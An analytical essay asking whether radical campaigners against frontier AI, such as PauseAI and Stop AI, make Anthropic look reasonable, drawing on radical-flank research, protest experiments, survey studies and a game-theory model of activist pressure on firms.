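# Does radical opposition to AI help the reputation of the most cautious developer?

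## What is the claim that radical opposition helps the most cautious AI developer?

Several campaign groups want governments to halt the development of more capable AI systems. They oppose every frontier company, meaning the few firms that build the most capable general-purpose systems. This includes Anthropic, which has the strongest public reputation for safety among those firms. Some people argue that this opposition helps Anthropic. They say that a company that promises to build carefully looks like the reasonable middle next to campaigners who reject all frontier development (rejectionists). The company would then gain sympathy and influence that might have gone to a moderate campaign group, and would become harder to constrain.

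A legislator might meet two visitors on the same afternoon. The first, a campaigner, tells her that no one knows how to control the systems AI companies are trying to build, and asks her to support a moratorium on developing more capable ones. The second, who works for an AI company, agrees that the risks are serious, offers outside audits of his company's models, and describes the safeguards it will add as the models improve. If she had met him alone, she might have wondered why a company should get to propose the terms of its own supervision, but after she has heard the campaigner, his offer sounds like a compromise.

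The scene is invented. The idea behind it is about fifty years old and comes from research on protest movements.

### From the women's movement to civil rights funding

In 1975 Jo Freeman, an American political scientist, used the term "radical flank" in a book on the women's liberation movement. She meant the more revolutionary women's groups, "against which other feminist organizations and individuals could appear respectable". Chenoweth and Schock (2017) report in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* that Freeman thought lesbian and socialist feminists had raised the bargaining power of reform organisations such as the National Organization for Women. She also thought that the radicals pressed mainstream groups to do more than those groups were willing to do. The claim about Anthropic includes the flattering contrast with radicals but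 leaves out this pressure.

Herbert Haines, an American sociologist, coined the phrase "radical flank effect" and tested the idea in a 1984 study of how outsiders funded civil rights organisations between 1957 and 1970. Many observers believed militant Black activists had provoked a white backlash against the whole movement. If so, moderate organisations should have lost outside money as the militants became prominent, rather than gaining it as they would if the militants had helped.

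Haines extended the work in a 1988 book. *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990) describes the book's data, which cover seven organisations from 1952 to 1970. Haines ranked them from most moderate to most radical: the National Urban League, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the Legal Defense and Educational Fund, the Southern Regional Council, the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC). He tried to establish how much income each received from outside sources, namely individuals, churches, unions, foundations, corporations and government. The moderates' outside income generally rose from 1957 on. The total for the movement rose dramatically in the 1960s, while the income of SNCC and CORE fell after 1965. Haines concluded that the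 radicals had benefited the moderates' finances. He argued similarly about legislation, noting that Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 during a racial crisis, and that those laws met old demands of the moderate groups.

As Morgan points out, 46 per cent of the outside income is either estimated or missing. This matters less than it might seem, because the gaps arose when CORE and the Southern Christian Leadership Conference refused to open their full records, and Haines had good figures for moderate groups such as the NAACP, whose income he wanted to explain. Timing is a more serious problem, because SNCC did not exist until 1960 and so cannot account for a rise that began in 1957. The income series also omits the Black Panthers and the Black Muslims, whose growing appeal supposedly drove white donors towards the moderates. And by 1967 donors had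 seen years of televised marches and several new federal laws, any of which might have moved them to give to the NAACP. Haines gave good reason to doubt that militancy had ruined the moderates, but the inference that it enriched them is weaker.

Chenoweth and Schock object more generally that most findings of a benefit to moderates come from studies of a single movement, often an American one. The benefit is hard to find in studies that compare many cases. William Gamson studied a random selection of 53 American challenges to authority between 1800 and 1945, and found that the existence of more militant organisations did not make less militant ones with the same general interests more likely to succeed. A group can also gain money without advancing its cause.

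### Gains, losses and who counts as radical

In *Radical Flank Effects*, Haines describes these effects as the ways radical groups' actions help or harm the reputation and effectiveness of more moderate actors. The effect is positive when a moderate actor gains support, money or influence because radicals are present, and negative when it is harmed because outsiders associate it with them. The same protest can have both effects, for example if it makes a foundation more generous to the moderates and a newspaper more hostile to them.

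Who counts as radical depends on the audience. Haines defines the term by how legitimate outsiders consider a group's aims, rhetoric and tactics. Chenoweth and Schock separate three things that scholars tend to mix: how a group acts, how much change it wants, and how willing it is to compromise. A group can be extreme on one of these and ordinary on another, as is roughly true of the best-known opponents of frontier AI.

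### The campaigners and the company

PauseAI, which began in 2023, asks for a pause on the development of advanced general-purpose AI, based on a binding international treaty. Da Rui and Fournes describe the group's strategy and size in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. PauseAI has spent under $600,000 in three years and has an organised presence in more than 15 countries. It drew 300 people to a march in London that Da Rui and Fournes call the largest AI safety protest to date. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leaders. Although PauseAI's demand is sweeping, its methods are mild, and it forbids its members to break the law.

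Stop AI opposes the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. The group became more widely known in November 2025, when OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from an activist with reported links to Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence, according to *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer.

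The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in California, has warned about superintelligence for about two decades and now argues for an international halt. ControlAI briefs politicians on the same danger. Da Rui and Fournes class both as "reformers", who work through institutions. They don't call PauseAI a "rebel" group, a label they reserve for groups that build on general anti-AI feeling. But a legislator who sees one organisation lobby for a halt and another protest for one may well not distinguish between them.

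Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Its reputation for caution rests on its safety research, its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy (which is voluntary and ties safeguards to the capabilities of its models), and the reason it gave for existing. The Effective Altruism Forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF* quotes that reason. The company argued that safety research has to include frontier systems because many of the most serious problems might only arise in systems near human level, so an organisation that wants to solve those problems must have such systems to work with.

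To a rejectionist, this justification is itself the offence. The forum post puts the company's statements under a heading about its "supposed reason for existence". Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, told Transformer that some people in AI safety still sort companies into good guys and bad guys, although "all frontier AI companies are participants in the same race to the bottom". Assessing the claim about radical opposition doesn't require settling this dispute, because a company's reputation can improve whether or not the company deserves it.

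### Four steps, and how each can fail

The claim is easier to test in pieces:

1. People whose opinion matters to the company (legislators, journalists, funders, possible recruits) compare it with the rejectionists.
2. In that comparison the company takes the middle place, and no moderate campaign group does.
3. The comparison raises the company's standing.
4. The higher standing entrenches the company: it gains power or freedom of action that makes it harder for outsiders to constrain.

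All four steps have to hold, so the claim can be unlikely even if each step is likely. As an illustration, if each step has a 70 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is about 24 per cent.

The legislator may never compare Anthropic with the radicals. *Harmony in Discord* (Rooney, 2024), an undergraduate thesis on the civil rights movement, sets out the political scientist Devashree Gupta's conditions for flank effects. Under these conditions, outsiders must notice that there are separate camps. If everyone who talks about AI catastrophe sounds alike to the legislator, she will see one odd group, with no separate radicals to compare the company with. Or she may compare Anthropic with its competitors. When BP acknowledged human-caused climate change in 1997, it looked moderate beside ExxonMobil without needing protesters for contrast.

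A politician may also decide based on how many of her constituents care about the issue. Da Rui and Fournes imagine a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing from ControlAI, mostly believes it, and does nothing because no voter has ever written to her about AI. They say they met a real example at their Brussels conference, where the parliamentarian Saskia Bricmont agreed with them and asked for more public support. A milder offer from a company would not change how many constituents such a politician hears from.

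Even if the comparison does happen, somebody else could take the middle position, as usually happens in the literature on movements. Insulate Britain, a group that blocked major roads to demand home insulation, was unpopular with the public. But Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, credits it with drawing attention to the issue, and more moderate groups in the same field then gained traction. In AI, the equivalent would be an organisation that wants licences and compulsory audits but not a moratorium. The claim about Anthropic holds only if no such organisation has the access, or perhaps the money, to take the middle position before the company does.

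A developer that looks moderate beside radical campaigners does not necessarily win approval. If a campaigner convinces a legislator that AI could kill a great many people, and a company representative then agrees that the danger is real, the legislator may think better of the company's candour but worse of what it is building. Experiments on radical flanks can test part of this by measuring what people think of a moderate group after they read about a radical one.

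Even a real gain in standing might not entrench the company. The legislator could like its offer of audits so much that she writes them into law, with penalties, leaving the company with less freedom than it had before the meeting. Under Gupta's remaining conditions, governments and other powerful outsiders prefer to concede nothing, but they reward moderates when they feel vulnerable and would give up little by conceding, so a government that feels no pressure over AI can admire Anthropic without giving it anything.

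### Three rival hypotheses

The first rival claim is that radical opposition taints the company. Anthropic and the rejectionists both talk about catastrophic risk, and people who dislike regulation have an obvious interest in treating the two as one. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, has warned that a popular movement "exposes reasonable AI safety organisations to association with perceived crackpot protesters", Transformer reports. His warning was about safety organisations, but a company that shares their vocabulary could suffer the same way. Gupta's account suggests that moderates get blamed for radicals when they fail to signal clearly that they differ from them. Anthropic can send that signal, and in 2023 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called an indefinite pause an extreme position. Doing so risks alienating those of the company's admirers who sympathise with a pause.

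On a different view, the opposition pushes the company towards stricter positions. Freeman describes this pressure, which could affect Anthropic through its own staff, many of whom share at least some of the campaigners' fears and may dislike being told they are part of the problem. Observers will find it hard to distinguish this effect from the one originally claimed, because a company that tightens its safeguards under attack may win praise for doing so. Its reputation then improves because it changed, rather than because of a flattering comparison.

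The last possibility is that the effect is too small to matter. Chenoweth and Schock take this possibility seriously for armed groups alongside nonviolent campaigns, and their reasons apply here too. Radicals may help in some cases and hurt in others, so that the average is near zero. They may also do both in the same case, if they make a journalist think better of Anthropic and a senator who hates doomsaying think worse of it. Or other causes may have much larger effects. PauseAI's whole budget since 2023 would not pay for much advertising, and a company's standing also depends on what its products do, who buys them and what goes wrong. If the average were zero because good and bad effects cancelled out, campaigners would still be interested, because they could choose their audience.

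### When the moderate is also the target

In Haines's definition, the moderate actors who gain or lose are "typically social movement organizations". The donors he studied chose among groups that all wanted to end racial discrimination, so a member of SNCC could believe that her militancy had served the cause even if it was the NAACP that received more money.

Anthropic is a target of the rejectionists' campaign, and it builds the thing they want to stop. The civil rights equivalent would be SNCC's militancy raising the public standing of a bus company that had slightly loosened its seating rules. The effect that Haines called positive would then be bad for the radicals and quite possibly for their cause. The old evidence is also harder to use here because a donor who preferred the NAACP to SNCC was choosing between two claimants for the same money. A legislator instead has to weigh a campaigner's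 request that she impose a rule against a company's request that she trust it to follow a rule of its own.

The company is partly inside the movement, though. Many people who worry about AI catastrophe do safety research at frontier labs, as Transformer notes, and some of them consider that work the best way to reduce the danger. They see Anthropic as a moderate wing in something close to Haines's sense, while de Simone sees it as another competitor in the AI race. How far the findings about the NAACP apply depends partly on which view the legislator already holds when meeting the company's representative.

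## Can a radical flank make someone else look reasonable?

Haines could not observe how much money the NAACP would have raised in the 1960s without the militants. Experimenters can get closer to that comparison by inventing a moderate group and describing it to everyone in the same words. Beforehand, some people read about a radical group and others read about another moderate one. If those who read about the radicals think better of the group described to everyone, reading about the radicals caused the difference.

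### Contrast, assimilation and identification

Suppose inspectors close a restaurant because of mice. A diner who hears about it may think better of the place next door, which passed its inspection, or she may avoid the whole street. Psychologists call it contrast when she judges the neighbour against the closed restaurant, and assimilation when she lumps the two together.

In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) apply both ideas to protest. Under contrast, someone who has just read about activists throwing stones sees a group that holds rallies as less extreme than she otherwise would. Most people think of themselves as reasonable, so she feels more similar to the group. This feeling, which psychologists call identification, makes her more willing to support it. Under assimilation, the stone-throwing makes the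 rallies look more extreme, so she identifies less with the group and supports it less.

Simpson and colleagues also consider an indirect effect. A reader who assumes that most people dislike the stone-throwers may conclude that most people prefer the other group, and may like that group more as a result.

Timing probably affects whether people contrast the two groups or assimilate them. Simpson and colleagues expect more contrast when someone hears about both groups in quick succession, and more assimilation when time passes in between. Contrast was therefore more likely for the legislator who met a campaigner and a company representative on the same afternoon. A voter who reads about Anthropic in the autumn and half remembers an AI protest from the spring may lump the two together as people who talk about the end of the world.

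### The compromise effect

Research on shopping points to another way radicals could help a company. In 1989 the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson described a tendency to choose the middle option from a range, especially among people who expect to justify their choice to others. Simonson and the psychologist Amos Tversky developed the idea in 1992. In their best-known example, people split about evenly between a cheap camera and a better, more expensive one. When people could also choose a third, even more expensive camera, more than half chose the one that was now in the middle. This is odd because the third camera gives people another alternative to the middle one, which should lower its share or leave it unchanged.

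Legislators have to justify their choices all the time, so they might be prone to this. In an example with invented numbers, 100 legislative staff must choose a policy on frontier AI.

| Policy | Two options | Moratorium added, no compromise effect | Moratorium added, with compromise effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 55 | 53 | 40 |
| Company safeguards | 45 | 35 | 48 |
| Moratorium | not offered | 12 | 12 |

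At first, 45 of them prefer company safeguards, which are limits that each developer sets for itself. When a moratorium is added to the list, 12 people choose it. Ten of these had picked company safeguards only because nothing stricter was available, and two had picked no limits. If there is no compromise effect, support for the company's preferred policy therefore drops from 45 to 35. If there is a compromise effect, 13 people who had wanted no limits switch to company safeguards because they now see them as the sensible middle, and support rises to 48.

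So the company loses ten supporters to the moratorium and gains 13 because of it. Whether it gains or loses overall depends on how many people want a moratorium. If 30 people chose it, 25 of them former supporters of company safeguards, the company's policy would have 33 supporters even after gaining the same 13 switchers, well below where it started.

Polls suggest that a moratorium may be too popular to serve as the unattractive extreme. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) reports baseline support for an AI ban of 39 per cent among Republicans and 28 per cent among Democrats, and support rose among people who read about AI deception in elections. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) found that the American public supported slowing advanced AI development in 2023. Favouring a ban in a poll commits a respondent to nothing, and legislators may find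 the idea much stranger than voters do. For a general audience, though, the example with 30 supporters is closer to the polls than the example with 12.

Which policy option is in the middle also depends on what else is on the list. If somebody adds compulsory licences, company safeguards are then near the permissive end of the range, alongside having no limits, and people who want a compromise may choose the licences instead.

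Unlike contrast, which changes what people think of an actor, the compromise effect changes which option they choose. A staff member could choose company safeguards because they are the easiest position to defend, yet trust the company no more than before. The company would then gain influence but not reputation. The experiments on radical flanks measure opinions of groups, so they are mainly evidence about contrast.

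### Experiments with invented campaigners

For their first experiment, Simpson and colleagues recruited 1,116 people through an online marketplace for paid tasks, with an equal mix of Republicans, Democrats and independents. Each participant read about two animal rights groups. The researchers varied the first group's goals and tactics. It wanted either better conditions on farms or a complete end to the human use of animals, and it either held marches and teach-ins or blocked traffic, poured blood and entrails over streets and meat trucks, and in some cases advocated violence. The second group, which was the same for everyone, held demonstrations with singing and speeches to draw attention to the treatment of farm animals.

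Participants who had read about radical tactics rated their support for the second group at 5.25 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.01 among those who had read about mild tactics. They also identified more with the second group.

The second experiment had 1,656 participants and involved two climate groups, one of them moderate. Depending on the condition, the other group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within a year. Its members either marched peacefully or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Average support for the moderate group was 73.15 out of 100 when the other group used radical tactics, compared with 69.31 when it used mild ones. Willingness to sign the moderate group's petition or attend one of its events was also higher after radical tactics, at 53.13 compared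 with 48.88.

Both gains in support are about 0.14 standard deviations. In a random pairing of one participant who read about radical tactics with one who read about mild tactics, the first would support the moderates more strongly about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The radical demands had much less effect. In the climate experiment, the call to end fossil fuels within a year had no significant effect on any opinion of the moderate group, and average support differed by about half a point out of 100. In the animal rights experiment, the radical demand strengthened people's identification with the moderates and their belief that others approved of the moderates, but it did not increase support. Simpson and colleagues suspect that outsiders treat activists' actions as better evidence than their stated demands.

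Another possible explanation is that the tactics in these experiments differed more than the demands did. On a 100-point scale, participants in the climate experiment rated the stone-throwers' tactics about 46 points more radical than the marchers', but rated the one-year deadline only about 26 points more radical than the 15-year one. If the benefit to moderates grows in proportion to how extreme the radicals seem, the more radical demand should have added about two points of support, which an experiment of this size could easily miss.

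For a group like PauseAI, which combines a sweeping demand with lawful methods, the results among people who read only about peaceful tactics matter more than the overall averages. Among those readers, support for the moderate climate group was 70.19 when the other group had a radical demand and 68.44 when it had a mild one. In the animal rights experiment, the figures were 5.12 and 4.90. Both differences suggest a small benefit. But if equal numbers of people read each of the four versions of the climate experiment, the margin of error on its difference is nearly four points either way, so the true effect could be a small loss or a gain about as large as the one from stone-throwing.

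Participants in both experiments read about the moderate group alongside either a radical group or a mild one, never alone. The results are therefore more direct evidence of what would happen if PauseAI became more moderate than of what would happen if it closed. Participants also read the two descriptions one after the other, which Simpson and colleagues acknowledge favoured contrast. Even so, some assimilation seems to have occurred. In the climate experiment, once the researchers accounted for how much participants thought others approved of the moderates, the remaining effect of radical tactics on support for the moderates was negative.

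In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) report two similar experiments, which they ran before they knew of Simpson's results. In the British one, 485 participants read an invented newspaper article about two student groups protesting against a university's decision to serve less green food. The main group held a peaceful demonstration and sent an email to staff and students. In one version, the smaller group was peaceful too. In another, its members harassed people who ignored their petition, and a security guard was injured at their demonstration. Average support for the main group was 4.12 out of 7 when the smaller group was violent and 3.36 when it was peaceful. The difference is half a standard deviation, more than three times the gain in Simpson's experiments.

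One detail of this result is hard for the contrast account to explain. If the violent group had made the main group look mild by comparison, readers should have rated the main group as less extreme. They rated it as slightly more extreme, at 2.32 out of 7 compared with 2.08, and still supported it more. They also identified with it more, by about 0.31 standard deviations, so perhaps the violent group's presence made readers want to side with the peaceful one.

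The American experiment (455 participants) used an invented campaign against fracking in Utah, in which the radical group rioted, vandalised the mayor's house and destroyed company property. Support for the moderate group rose by only 0.16 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. The gain was clearer among participants with strong environmental sympathies and absent among unsympathetic ones, but the difference between these two kinds of participant was not statistically significant. Participants supported the radical group much less when the other group was peaceful than when both were violent, and this loss was larger than the moderates' gain.

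Dasch and colleagues suggest that differences in the article may explain part of the gap between the two countries. The American version described the two groups as halves of one movement that had split over tactics, while the British version gave them no shared history. If shared history makes people lump groups together, that matters for Anthropic, whose staff and critics often come from the same circles.

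The large British result has not held up well so far. *Replication of The Radical Flank* (Kane, 2025) repeated the experiment with 127 Americans and found almost no difference in support for the main group (0.03 standard deviations). The replication is small and self-published, and its participants were less conservative and less often female than those in the original study. By a rough calculation, its result is hard to reconcile with a gain of half a standard deviation but easily consistent with one of 0.14. The average of all five comparisons, weighted by number of participants, is about 0.17, so the gain is probably real but small. In all five comparisons, the radicals used or advocated violence.

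### Two real campaigns

In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil repeatedly stopped traffic on the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing onto gantries over it during a week of protest. Social Change Lab knew of the plan in advance and had the polling company YouGov survey a representative sample just before and just after the blockade. 1,415 people answered both times. The share who said they supported Friends of the Earth, an older and milder environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent.

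This before-and-after rise proves little, because COP27, the annual United Nations climate conference, took place in the same fortnight and could also have raised support. So Social Change Lab looked at changes in individuals. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown the most also tended to increase their support for Friends of the Earth the most. Each extra point of awareness was associated with 0.09 extra points of support. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, so even if this link is entirely causal, it accounts for only about 0.02 points of the 0.06-point rise in average support.

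Readers of the results also worried that people exaggerate what they know. Around 60 per cent of respondents claimed to have heard of a fictional organisation. Someone who likes to seem well informed about the environment might claim to know Just Stop Oil and also speak well of Friends of the Earth. Comparing each person's answers before and after removes the effect of a fixed habit of exaggeration, but not the effect of a growing interest in the climate during a fortnight of conference news. Social Change Lab fairly replies that such an interest should also have raised the same people's support for climate policies, and growing awareness of Just Stop Oil did not go with greater support.

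The blockade had no detectable effect on whether people would sign a petition for Friends of the Earth, donate to it or attend its events. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues later published the survey in a journal as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024). Brent Simpson also led the 2022 experiments, so the survey is not a fully independent check on them.

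*Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) is a German study that provides evidence over a longer period. It draws on 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments from eight outlets, four on the left and four on the right. The moderates were Fridays for Future, which organised authorised demonstrations, and the radicals were Last Generation, which blocked roads and vandalised property. A language model rated how favourable each text was to Fridays for Future, and the researchers checked its ratings against human ones.

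Mayrhofer and colleagues compared how recent coverage of the radical group, Last Generation, and the moderate group, Fridays for Future, affected news articles' stance towards the moderates. The odds of a more favourable stance were 20 per cent higher after ten additional articles about Last Generation than after ten about Fridays for Future. The difference arose because articles became less favourable to Fridays for Future as coverage of its own protests increased. Their stance stayed about the same when coverage of Last Generation increased.

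Ten more articles about Last Generation in the previous 30 days raised the odds of a more favourable comment about Fridays for Future by 7 per cent at left-leaning outlets and lowered them by 5 per cent at right-leaning ones. People who comment on news sites are unusually engaged in politics, so these figures are a poor guide to how the average German reacts. They may be a better guide to how people who write to politicians react.

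The gains did not last. Over the whole period, left-leaning commenters became friendlier to the moderate Fridays for Future as protest coverage accumulated, but each hundred articles about the radical Last Generation raised the odds of a friendly comment by only 7 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for each hundred about Fridays for Future itself. These results don't support the idea that a company can build a lasting reputation on the contrast with its critics.

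### Does the cause pay?

A moderate group can gain while the cause it shares with the radicals loses. In *The Activist's Dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff argue that extreme protest damages the cause. An abstract of the work, titled *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, reports three experiments on animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests. In each, extreme tactics lowered support because people identified less with the movement.

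Other experiments have not found this damage. In Simpson and colleagues' research, radical tactics did not change participants' answers about eating less meat or about climate policy. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two further studies, with 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in Britain. Participants read about either a peaceful rally or activists who blockaded property and spray-painted it. The disruptive protest turned people against the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that it lowered support for the wider climate movement.

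The findings may differ because Feinberg and colleagues measured feelings about the movement whose members had behaved badly, while Simpson and colleagues also offered people a separate, named group to prefer. A person who dislikes a road blockade and knows of only one climate group has no other group to support. If so, campaigners for AI safety do worst when the public has heard only of the radicals.

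### Marching and blockading

The people called radical in the argument about Anthropic mostly have radical demands rather than radical tactics. In the experiments, a radical demand from a peaceful group brought the moderates no clear benefit. The claim that PauseAI's marches make Anthropic look reasonable therefore relies on the part of the theory with the least evidence.

The first reservation is that Feinberg and colleagues count inflammatory rhetoric as an extreme tactic, along with blocking traffic and damaging property. A campaigner who says that an AI company is about to kill everyone's children may strike some listeners as extreme even if she has a police permit to protest. The second is that legislators, who know far more about policies than the average survey participant, may pay more attention to a demand than the public does.

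A group that blockaded data centres would be closer to the radicals in these studies, but it is far from obvious that Anthropic would be the moderate that gained. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* identifies Just Stop Oil's main demand as a ban on new oil and gas developments in the North Sea. The M25 survey's questionnaire, *Radical Flank Effect Survey Questions*, treats an end to new oil and gas licences as a demand of both Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth. So Friends of the Earth, the organisation that gained, wanted much the same thing as the radicals but asked for it lawfully. In AI, PauseAI fits that description. A blockade might make polite supporters of a moratorium look reasonable, which is the opposite of what the argument about Anthropic predicts.

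### From a campaign group to a company

None of the studies described so far measured opinions of a firm, and a limited search found no radical-flank experiment about AI. Simpson and colleagues leave open whether the effect exists outside social movements, and suggest testing it on factions within a political party. Applying it to a company is a larger extrapolation than applying it to party factions, for several reasons.

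Much of the effect in the experiments came through identification, which Dasch and colleagues measured with statements such as "I feel similar to the protesters". People can feel loyal to a company, but it is less natural to feel similar to a business that sells software subscriptions. If the effect depends on identification, a company may benefit less than a group of peaceful students would. It could still benefit from the compromise effect, which doesn't require people to like the company.

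The radicals in the experiments also opposed the same target as the moderates, such as meat producers or a fracking company, and did not attack the moderates themselves. Rejectionists attack Anthropic by name, so people who hear about them also hear accusations against the company and may believe some of them. An experiment that only mentions a radical group in the background would not measure this effect.

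Dasch and colleagues measured support by asking whether people would donate to a group or join its protests, but support for Anthropic means trusting it to set its own limits and accepting those limits in place of a law.

An experiment to fill the gap would give everyone the same description of an invented AI company that publishes its own safety rules. Before that, participants would read one of four things:

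1. nothing about campaigners
2. an article about a group that marches for compulsory audits
3. an article about a group that marches for a moratorium
4. an article about a group that wants a moratorium and blockades company offices

Half the people who read about a moratorium group would also learn that it accuses this particular company of recklessness, making six versions in all. The version with no campaigners, which existing experiments lack, would show whether radical critics help the company or merely hurt it less than moderate ones do. Comparing the march for audits with the march for a moratorium would isolate the effect of a radical demand.

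Participants would then rate how reasonable the company seems and how far they trust it to limit itself. They would also choose among no limits, company safeguards, compulsory licences and a moratorium. This choice matters more than the ratings, because the argument about Anthropic holds only if people move from licences to company safeguards. If the moratorium group instead moved people from no limits to licences, the radicals would have helped regulation, even if the company's ratings had also risen. The researchers could compare the participants with the wider public by reusing questions from *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which asked people how strongly they supported slowing AI development, banning AI smarter than humans, and banning data centres large enough to train it.

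The experiment would have to be large. In an earlier plan for a replication, Kane calculated that a study needs 615 people per version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.16 standard deviations. Six versions would take 3,690 people, and detecting an effect half that size would take about four times as many. A second session, in which people read about the company a month after reading about the campaigners, would test whether contrast turns into assimilation with time.

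Researchers could recruit that many members of the public, but not that many legislators, since the United States Congress has only 535 voting members. They could run a smaller study with legislative staff, but it would detect only effects several times larger than those that Simpson and colleagues found.

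## Do activists go easier on a firm that regulates itself?

The participants in those experiments only had to give an opinion. A company under attack from campaigners has to decide whether to concede anything, and that depends on how much a campaign would harm it as well as on who looks reasonable. Even if nobody thinks better of Anthropic because of its radical critics, those critics could help it by improving the terms on which it deals with everyone else.

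### A threat and a way out of it

Activists engage in private politics when they try to change a company's conduct without going through government. They might organise a boycott, picket shops, or buy shares to embarrass the directors with a shareholder resolution. Rainforest Action Network (RAN), an American environmental group, started in 1985 without a large budget or a legal department. Mongabay's *How an activist network built pressure without political power* (2026) describes how RAN's early campaigns used boycotts, nonviolent direct action and media spectacle against targets including Burger King and Mitsubishi.

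RAN later targeted the office-supply chain Staples over paper from companies accused of deforestation in Indonesia. According to *The Radical Flank Revisited* (Grandy and Hiatt, 2023), Staples responded to protests and a consumer boycott by cooperating with the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), a group with milder methods. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron, Neale and Rao, 2016) names Greenpeace as the partner instead. In that account, Staples stopped buying from an Indonesian supplier, resumed when the supplier pledged to preserve forests, and agreed to work with Greenpeace to monitor the pledge, while RAN protested at its stores. The two accounts may describe different episodes. Greenpeace is not a timid organisation, but it could act as the moderate group while RAN was protesting.

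A partner like EDF can offer a company expertise and a public endorsement. It can also offer some protection, because a chain can tell customers who ask about the protesters that it works with respected environmentalists. That protection is worth more when the protesters can do more damage, so EDF can ask for more in return. In a survey of businesses that Baron, Neale and Rao cite, EDF was among the "Trusted Partners", while RAN was among "The Uninvited" even though its credibility rating was about average.

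So far the radicals have helped a moderate campaign group at the company's expense. The argument about Anthropic holds only if a company with a good record also gets better terms than its competitors.

### A game with two firms and two activist groups

Baron, Neale and Rao study this possibility with a formal game set in online advertising. Two firms have developed ways to identify internet users, and each can earn $100 from its technology. Tracker maximises profit and has no privacy policy. Adcom regulates itself, and its basic privacy policy already costs it $10 of the $100.

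Two activist groups want stronger privacy protections. PrivacyPlus is cooperative and endorses a firm that adopts them. Stryker is confrontational and threatens a damaging hacking campaign. The game has four stages:

1. PrivacyPlus decides how much money, if any, to give to Stryker's campaign. (In another version, Stryker requests the money.)
2. The firms see the threat, and each offers PrivacyPlus a privacy policy without knowing what the other has offered. The size of an offer is the profit the firm would give up.
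3. PrivacyPlus chooses one firm, which adopts the policy it offered and receives an endorsement worth $20.
4. Stryker campaigns against the other firm, which gives in and adopts protections that cost it as much as the threatened harm.

Suppose Stryker threatens $30 of harm. A firm that PrivacyPlus rejects loses $30. A firm that it chooses gains $20 from the endorsement and pays its offer, so it will offer up to $50, which would leave it with the same $30 loss. If neither firm expects special treatment, competition pushes both offers to $50. PrivacyPlus threatens nobody, but $30 of the $50 it receives comes from Stryker's threat.

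Now suppose PrivacyPlus might prefer one of the firms. The model represents this with a bonus, *b*, which PrivacyPlus adds to Adcom's offer before comparing it with Tracker's. The firms don't know the exact bonus, only that it is equally likely to lie anywhere between a lowest value *b₁* and a highest value *b₂*. If *r* is the value of the endorsement, and *hA* and *hT* are the harms that Stryker threatens to inflict on Adcom and Tracker, the equilibrium offers are:

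Adcom's offer = *r* + (2*hA* + *hT*)/3 − (2*b₂* − *b₁*)/3

Tracker's offer = *r* + (2*hT* + *hA*)/3 − (*b₂* − 2*b₁*)/3

In the paper's example, Adcom is the firm that regulates itself. The bonus lies between −$2 and $8, so PrivacyPlus favours Adcom by $3 on average. When each firm faces a $30 threat, Adcom offers $44 and Tracker offers $46, but PrivacyPlus still picks Adcom 60 per cent of the time. Adcom also keeps more of its profit, losing $26.40 on average while Tracker loses $28.40.

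But Adcom would have its $2 advantage over Tracker even if Stryker, the confrontational group, threatened neither firm. If Stryker threatened both with $45 instead of $30, each would lose another $15 and the gap would stay at $2. Stryker can widen the gap only by threatening Adcom less than Tracker. In the model, a third of any difference between the two threats goes to the firm that faces the milder one, so if Stryker threatened Tracker with $45 and Adcom with $30, Adcom's advantage would grow by $5.

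The game offers only limited support for the idea that radicals help the cautious developer. A threat to both firms makes both poorer, and a milder threat to Adcom helps it mainly relative to its competitor. That relative advantage could still matter a great deal in an industry where companies compete for customers and investors. The game leaves out any reputation Adcom might gain from the contrast with Stryker.

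### How people played it

The equations don't predict which firm, if any, activists would prefer. To find out, Baron, Neale and Rao recruited people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and gave each person one role in a game. After they dropped participants who had misunderstood the game, 837 remained. Most earned between $1.00 and $1.50 for 6 to 12 minutes, depending partly on how well they did.

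Participants playing PrivacyPlus saw offers that a computer drew at random from the same range for both firms, and 69 per cent chose Adcom. By a rough calculation from the paper's estimates, Adcom could have offered about $10 less than Tracker and half of them would still have chosen it. Adcom's existing privacy policy cost the same amount, so perhaps participants simply counted it as part of Adcom's offer. They were also more likely to choose Adcom if they expected to achieve a strong policy with the firm they picked. Baron, Neale and Rao suggest that some saw Adcom as "soft", meaning readier to adopt further protections.

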